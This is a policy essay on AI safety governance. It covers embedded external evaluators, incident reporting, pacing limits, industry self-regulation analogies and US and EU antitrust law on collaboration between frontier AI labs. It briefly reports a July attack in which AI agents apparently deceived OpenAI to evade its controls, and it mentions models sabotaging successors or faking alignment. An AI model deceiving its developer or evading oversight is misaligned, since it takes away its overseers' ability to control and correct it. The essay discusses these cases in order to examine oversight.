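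Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might sabotage its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either model. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation that hopes to do embedded evaluation, so it has a stake in the argument, but the July attack supports it.

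Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the METR staff almost as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removal was justified.

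Not every evaluator at Anthropic has these rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also expects them to understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have the values its developer wants.

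OpenAI's programme is more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which are described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under.

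Several researchers think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. That could discourage the employees with the most to say from coming forward. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

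In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he noticed that it presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI can plausibly say it has kept to the Accord, which requires only an independent evaluator. So a common standard can also lower expectations, if a company that promised more starts to measure itself against the weaker standard.

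Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants METR. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit. Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out, and METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism. But Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss. A law requiring every frontier company to accept evaluators, as Amodei now proposes, would protect their authority better than any voluntary contract. Illinois has already moved towards compulsory checks with its own audit law.

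In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This kind of legal protection, called a safe harbor, gives developers a reason to seek certification. But if developers can choose among certifiers, the certifiers may compete by being lenient, which would shift the race to the bottom from developers to certifiers. Amodei opposes this kind of trade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval Amodei's statement that complying with AI laws should not shield a company that fails to take reasonable care.

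### Reporting accidents

When one company's agents get out of control, its rivals need to know how it happened so that they can check their own. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours. Under the EU's code of practice, the deadline ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

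The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would have to qualify in another way, for example as a case in which the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and showed that the risk of catastrophe had increased. Other companies can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, so a good reporting rule would cover both.

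Companies also have a reason to record as little as possible. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The lawsuit may be justified, but other companies will have noticed that a list of incidents can become evidence against them. Aviation deals with this by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they quickly report unintentional mistakes. Amodei would require companies to publish serious incidents and share sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. This would protect secrets, but companies would still fear being sued.

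### A limit on pace

A speed limit would be harder to write. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggested that each company work out how fast it could safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless the promise would let a demonstrably less careful competitor get ahead. This exception has the same weakness as the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, since one reckless developer can release all the others from their commitments.

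Amodei proposes a shared waiting period. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. He wants the law to prevent its full form, in which humans are not involved. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. According to Mynavi News, the company can still use the new model for safety and security research during that time if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

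If a company trained a much stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8% of each cycle and a 90-day wait about half. The longer wait would give researchers a serious chance to study the new model. But the company could keep using the previous model to speed up its work, and it could avoid the rule by making many small improvements that aren't "significant" individually. Somebody outside the company would have to decide what counts as significant and check what the new model was doing. Embedded evaluators could check the model if they had enough access.

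Amodei also wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf asks who should be in charge of that. He agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei partly agrees with Karpf. Stanton quotes Amodei's November essay as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

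For now, nobody in the United States has the power to set such a limit. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act have not produced a federal standard, and Stanton reports AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. If a federal law passes, Amodei wants it to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas.

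The main arrangements differ most in who checks and what happens to a company that doesn't comply:

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies, at regular meetings | Internal teams and an outside evaluator | No legal penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No outside inspector | No legal penalty |
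| Amodei's outline | Congress and regulators | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | The government can block training or release |
| EU AI Act | EU law, with a code of practice | The AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State law, but each company writes its own framework | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
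| New York's RAISE Act | State law, but each company writes its own framework | An office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### A regulator run by the industry

Demis Hassabis has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), something between a voluntary forum and a government agency. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the US brokerage firms it regulates. It writes rules, inspects firms and fines those that break the rules. It can also expel a firm, which is a serious threat because federal law requires most firms that trade with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

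An AI version of FINRA could hire people who understand the technology and update its tests faster than a legislature could. It would also need the two features that give FINRA its power: compulsory membership, so that a company couldn't leave because it disliked a ruling, and oversight by a government agency, so that the largest companies couldn't write rules to suit themselves. Such rules could also raise antitrust problems.

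Nuclear power companies founded a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant about every two years and grades the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the heads of the other companies learn them, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. A bad grade can therefore embarrass a company and cost it money.

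*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that the companies went along with this because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country. Each company's future therefore depended on its least careful peer. But peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after operators slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and top executives left. The regulator's power to close a plant made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore.

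Nuclear companies also had less reason to compete than AI developers do, because most of them were local monopolies when INPO began. Later reforms tested whether competition would undo the improvement. From the late 1990s, almost half of the 103 US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the market. The economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others, using measures that included unplanned shutdowns, fires, the regulator's enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

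Hausman's study shows that competition need not damage safety in a closely supervised industry. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so an owner that sells power on the market has a strong incentive to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. AI companies have a similar incentive to make their agents reliable, but a much weaker one to prevent harm to strangers. Both groups of reactors also remained under INPO and the government regulator throughout, so the study can't show what would have happened without that supervision.

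### What happened without penalties

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on topics like pollution, accident prevention and the safe transport of chemicals. Members had to commit to the codes, but for many years no outsider checked whether they followed them, and the association did not expel companies that broke them.

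Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more toxic substances. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Members and non-members both reduced their pollution, but members improved no faster than comparable companies that stayed out, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Companies could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it asked of them.

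Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using statistical methods to account for differences between companies that chose to join and those that did not. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants studied fell by about 4% a year over the same period, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress.

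*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found almost the opposite for accidents. Across 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005, membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. An obvious explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest, but done little to make them protect other people.

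If AI follows the same pattern, a voluntary body could do a lot to stop companies from losing control of their agents or having their models stolen, because those failures hurt the companies too. It would probably do less about harms that fall on outsiders and are hard to trace, such as a criminal using a model to plan an attack. Preventing those would require inspections and penalties for companies. Responsible Care is also a reason for caution about the Accord, which similarly combines broad commitments with no sanctions. The Accord at least includes outside evaluation from the beginning, but the companies have agreed to it under a government that has shown little interest in punishing them.

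### Comparing one company with another

A common standard makes competition fairer only if customers, investors and regulators can tell which companies follow it. Otherwise, a careful company still pays for tests that its rivals only claim to run. Comparing companies in this way is currently difficult.

To compare the companies' written commitments, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores like these make vague promises easier to spot and give companies a reason to improve their frameworks. But the scores depend partly on how much weight the researchers gave each criterion, and a company can write an excellent framework and then not follow it.

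Companies' test results can be compared only if everyone tests in the same way. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. A company that lets it try once has a 2% chance of seeing it succeed, while one that lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. The second company has been more careful, but its model will probably look more dangerous. Results also depend on which tools the model can use and whether it detects that it is being tested. A common standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and how companies report results, as well as the list of dangerous tasks.

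INPO can compare nuclear plants because it sends its own teams to inspect all of them and grades them on one scale. The closest thing the AI industry has to a common inspector is METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR has the access of an employee at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it has two defined assessments. If it reports more problems at Anthropic, that may simply be because it could look in more places.

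## When cooperation between rivals becomes collusion

An evaluator who works inside several rival companies could tell each how fast the others are advancing, which would help them keep to an agreement to slow down. Members of a cartel, a group of sellers who agree not to compete, need the same kind of information about one another's prices or output. A cartel also works like the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because each member holds back as long as the others do and threatens to compete at full strength if they don't. The two should differ in who benefits. A cartel's restraint benefits its members at their customers' expense, whereas safety cooperation should protect people outside the industry.

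### The case against the leading companies

Andrew Ferguson suspects that the leading AI companies want protection from competitors. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law with the Justice Department. In September 2026 he said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an antitrust exemption and described the companies as "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, quotes him as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a business term for keeping competitors out of a profitable market.

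Aidan Gomez of Cohere similarly objected to a few laboratories in one country deciding how fast everyone can develop AI. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The companies that write a safety rule can set it at a level that only they can meet. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $50 billion, and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. A rule can also favour the leading companies' way of doing business. If every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, no open-weight developer can comply, however safe its models are.

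A joint slowdown would help the leading AI companies even if AI were harmless. Each spends heavily on chips and training partly because the others do. If they agreed to slow down, they could all spend less while customers kept paying for the existing models. Customers would wait longer for better models and miss the price cuts that a strong new rival can force. Sellers in many industries would like such an agreement, so the companies' willingness to slow down together is weak evidence that they believe AI is dangerous.

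This argument is hard to dismiss, partly because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. An executive can sincerely fear AI and also profit from a slowdown. But the argument applies to some proposals much better than others. California and New York exempt small developers from most of their requirements, so those laws mainly burden the leaders. A slowdown that bound only the most advanced models would let everyone else catch up. A proposal from the leaders to slow down the companies behind them as well would be much more suspicious. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises.

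### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) analyzes how this ban applies to AI companies.

A plaintiff first has to show that the companies agreed on something. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay raises no problem. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2007 that rivals don't break section 1 merely by watching one another and behaving alike. Fudenberg and Koh's companies could therefore pace themselves lawfully if each simply matched the other's speed. Real companies would find this difficult, because they need a shared idea of the right pace, and if they settle on one at a meeting, they have made an agreement.

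Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts reason that such agreements are so often harmful that it isn't worth examining each one. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

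Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court accepted something close to Coleman's claim that competition rests on shared rules. Teams can't play each other unless they agree on the size of the field and the number of players, so the Court applied the rule of reason. It still struck down the NCAA's limits on televised games, because football didn't need them and they left viewers with fewer games. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would find it harder than a sports league to argue that their product depends on cooperation.

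Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerously poor work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous. AI developers who defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making a very similar argument.

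AI companies would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. A common test, for example, would let buyers compare the safety of models and give developers a reason to compete on it. The engineers could hardly make this argument, because their rule stopped clients from comparing prices. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient towards a carefully monitored pause in AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

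He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to find out. The federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover triple damages. If an illegal slowdown cost customers $1 billion, the companies could owe them $3 billion.

Fear of a lawsuit may also deter cooperation that is legal. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, but only on publicly available ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have worried about regulators. This is a guess, and a company has obvious commercial reasons to keep its unreleased models from a rival. Just Security also blames this fear for the lack of a coordinated response to distillation.

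### Protections that fall short

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research and standard-setting. Courts must judge this work under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages, which in the example would be $1 billion instead of $3 billion. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover companies that design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict what members may sell or that divide up a market, so it may not cover a joint pause. Its protection for joint ventures also requires a contract, so informal cooperation is more exposed.

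From 2000, the two federal agencies also had guidelines explaining how they would judge collaborations between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and later blamed it on "spite and resentment", according to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. His record suggests that he objects to special treatment for AI companies rather than to all cooperation between rivals. In February 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines.

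Restoring the old guidelines alone would do little to protect a common rule. Their "safety zones" covered collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. A joint research project qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Suppose that only five companies can build frontier models. Two could work together and leave three outside, but if a third joined, the project would no longer qualify. The zone protected collaborations that most rivals stayed out of, but a common rule works only if nearly all of them take part. Another safety zone, for competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less, has the same problem.

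The White House Accord doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law when they meet to agree on standards, either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known and approved, but the Court held that officials could not grant immunity for a scheme Congress had not authorised. If Congress required a pause, however, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring.

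### The European rule

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under European Union law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict or distort competition. It can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, so American companies can't avoid it by signing an agreement in California. Fines can be as high as 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

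Companies can, in principle, defend any kind of agreement under Article 101(3), even a restriction of output. They have to show four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Each restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

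A joint slowdown therefore has a possible defence in Europe that US courts might refuse to hear. The defence would still be hard to establish, because the companies would have to prove that a milder measure, such as better monitoring, could not have made their models equally safe. If every frontier developer joined, they would also have to show that some competition remained.

Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious legal concerns. They set out to find lawful ways for companies to cooperate, so their conclusion applies to well-designed agreements and may not hold for the ones companies actually sign.

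A badly designed standard can even make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel cars. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers could clean exhaust fumes better than the law required, but they used technical meetings to avoid competing on it, for example by agreeing on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. AI companies that agree on a common level of safety could similarly remove one another's reason to exceed it, so a shared minimum must leave each company free to do better.

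### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk. If Anthropic discovers a network of fake accounts that is distilling Claude, it can tell OpenAI which internet addresses the network uses. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should cover information about weaknesses in AI models and new methods of misuse. The risk rises if companies also exchange prices or release dates, or if they jointly refuse to serve certain customers, which a court could treat as a boycott. Each company should therefore decide for itself which accounts to close.

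A shared test method is slightly riskier, even though each company decides for itself how to respond to the results. The main danger is that established companies could design the test to suit themselves. An expert on *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel organised by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

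Makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings, worked together to block competition from plastic conduit, which a private association was about to approve in its model electrical code. Before the association's 1980 meeting, the steel companies recruited about 230 people to join it and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The companies argued that plastic was dangerous in a fire, but even a genuine safety concern can help a company keep a rival out. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that one of the companies could be liable under antitrust law.

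Project Glasswing falls somewhere in the middle. In this consortium, Anthropic gave selected organisations exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview, to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AI Central reports that an April article in *ProMarket*, a publication on competition policy, argued that the arrangement could violate section 1. A company can usually choose its customers, and it makes sense for defenders to find weaknesses before attackers do. The legal risk would be greater if the members helped decide who else could join, since they could shut out their competitors. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and consider how long the exclusivity lasted, whether outsiders could qualify and how much they lost by not having the model.

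A shared threshold for release is riskier because it determines which products reach the market. A company that helps set the threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes, as AI Central points out. The companies have a reasonable defence if they publish a recommended threshold and each decides separately whether to follow it, but a weaker one if they promise each other to follow it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme goes further, because one developer's failed test stops the others from working on similar models. Felstead thinks a single independent auditor who applied objective tests would make this easier to defend, but the companies' promises would still work much like a joint limit on output.

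A joint slowdown is the riskiest of the five. It delays products that may be safe. To make it effective, the companies have to specify the pace, let somebody check it and act against anyone who cheats, all of which also helps a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement. An embedded evaluator could add to the evidence by telling each company how fast the others were advancing, because companies can make an illegal agreement through a go-between. Having the evaluator report to a regulator would be safer.

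Even OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that came close to building AGI could raise antitrust problems. OpenAI is free to stop competing unilaterally, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement.

### Exemptions and other remedies

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued in September that existing laws can deal with dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. According to Mondaq, he added that legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because it is already legal. OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several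 weeks.

They are probably right about threat information and common tests. But Kanter's view that companies can be safe without coordinating assumes that being careful won't put a company at a competitive disadvantage. If it does, someone has to make the other companies be careful too, and the question is whether that should be the companies themselves or the government. One member of the Chamber's panel preferred government regulation in advance to an antitrust exemption.

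Most of the panel, which published its views in November, opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several members pointed to existing procedures. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which explains whether the department expects to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, the current head of the Antitrust Division, promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern.

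Just Security warns that these procedures often take months, so they are too slow for an emergency. They also don't bind private plaintiffs or the states, although a court may consider the agencies' views. The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September but had apparently not issued it by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance.

One panel member raised a more serious problem. If the *Professional Engineers* decision prevents courts from excusing harm to competition because of a safety benefit, the agencies arguably can't excuse it either. This expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change their guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But guidance can't make an illegal agreement legal. It may be enough for the legally safer kinds of cooperation, but companies that want to agree on a slowdown will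 probably need an exemption from Congress.

Felstead wants Congress to create a safe harbor for cooperation on safety. He suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act so that companies could limit output when this demonstrably reduced a risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. He also suggests copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal of that law, ArcaMax reports.

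Amodei has called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. A waiver's wording determines how narrow it is, and Congress already has a detailed proposal.

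### What the Senate bill would allow

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Besides information sharing, the bill would exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI in order to reduce serious security risks. Those risks include loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. This is much broader than the narrow exemption for sharing threat information that NDTV Profit described. It also goes beyond the threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks mentioned in Google's endorsement, published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

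The companies would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no time limit on the slowdown. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so a startup might never learn that its largest competitors had agreed to delay their models, or why.

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. The bill tolerates other purposes only if they are insubstantial. This would be hard to prove, because a slowdown would save every member money. A plaintiff could search the companies' emails for signs that executives had welcomed the savings, and cautious lawyers might advise against relying on the exemption.

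The part of the bill that covers slowdowns protects competition less than the part on sharing information, which alone explicitly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an illegal agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase the security risks overall. But if an honest agreement made AI slightly safer and enormously harmed competition, the exemption would still apply, and the attorney general would have no antitrust case.

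In June, Representative Latta of Ohio offered a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that better addresses Ferguson's concern. Companies planning a slowdown would have to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general. Either could go to court after determining that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if their motives were good. That would let the agencies consider what customers and smaller developers stood to lose. But Latta's version would also keep the notices secret.

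Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Including the exemption in a draft does not make it law, and NDTV Profit described the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal in 2026 as slim.

### A fair floor or a barrier

Ferguson's objection would be much weaker if smaller developers helped write the common standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, has no startups among its members, and SpaceXAI doesn't belong either. Even with open membership, the voting rules have to stop any one group from dominating, because the steelmakers outvoted their rivals in an open association. Customers and independent researchers should also have seats.

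Published criteria would let a newcomer learn what it must do before spending money on a model. They would also let outsiders notice a requirement that only those who wrote it can meet. Some test questions have to stay secret, because publishing them could help someone build a weapon or let a developer train its model to pass. But the standard can still specify what the test measures, what result counts as a failure and how a developer can appeal.

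The duties should depend on how dangerous a model is. A small company whose model can't do serious damage shouldn't have to pay for the tests that a frontier model needs. But not every small company should be exempt, because a small company can also distil or build a dangerous model. If a public agency ran the most expensive tests for free, a small company with a dangerous model could be held to the same standard as its larger rivals without spending a fifth of its revenue on those tests.

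Lawyers also advise companies to keep making their own decisions. Mondaq recommends that companies define a collaboration narrowly, exchange as little commercially sensitive information as possible and consider whom it might exclude. Under this approach, competitors could agree on how to test a model, but each would decide alone whether and when to release it. This lowers the legal risk considerably but leaves the collective action problem unsolved, because a company can still release a model despite poor test results.

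Public oversight could avoid this problem. An industry body could develop the tests, and a legislature or regulator could decide which results should stop a release and how long any slowdown should last. The companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, because they would be obeying a law instead of making promises to each other. They could still try to shape the law in their favour, so the regulator would have to hear from smaller developers and customers before setting a limit, and publish its reasons.

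## Opening the market and sharing the gains

Even if a regulator listens to small developers and customers before it limits the leading companies, a few companies may still end up with most of the gains from AI. Gains reach other people either through competition, when rivals cut prices, sell to more people and give customers more choice, or through deliberate sharing, when companies give away profits or governments tax and redistribute them. The claim that the gains stay with a few unless rivals cooperate is true only if neither competition nor deliberate sharing works without that cooperation.

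### What a given ability costs

Researchers measure the effect on customers by tracking the price of the cheapest model that can reach a given test score. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad exam of general knowledge. The price of that performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, when a small Google model offered it.

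Studies disagree about how fast prices usually fall. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a factor of only 5 to 10.

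Part of the difference is probably that Gundlach measured the cost of running a whole test, while Cottier measured the price per token. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model uses five times as many tokens, the customer's bill only halves. Gundlach's measure is closer to what customers pay. Even if that cost fell by a factor of 5 a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years.

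Competition explains only part of this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods alone cut costs by a factor of about 3 a year, and chips have improved too. A monopolist would also have seen its costs fall, but it would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

The newest abilities can be expensive even while older ones get cheaper. Anthropic charged members of Project Glasswing $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, five times its price for Claude Opus 4.6. Falling prices help a school that can manage with last year's model more than a hospital that needs this year's model to defend itself against attackers.

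### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, because any cloud company can host them and few customers will pay much more for a closed model that does the same job. This limit weakens as open models fall further behind closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at only about three months. But in early 2026, when most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, it found on the same index that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is within Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months. His company sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but a gap of half a year or more seems a reasonable guess.

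The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as a year ago. If that is true of all frontier models, a model six months behind today is as far behind in ability as a model twelve months behind was a year ago.

Cheap models also help only the people who use them. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance and cost 87% less, yet accounted for only about a fifth of use. They estimated that customers could save around $25 billion a year by switching. Some of those customers were presumably paying for reliability or convenience that tests don't measure, so the real saving may be smaller.

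Prices fell this quickly without any agreement between the leading developers on standards or pace. This is evidence against the claim that the benefits of AI need such an agreement to spread. It is weaker evidence about the future, because prices could stop falling if a few companies gained control of the chips, data or customers that every competitor needs.

### Principles for an open market

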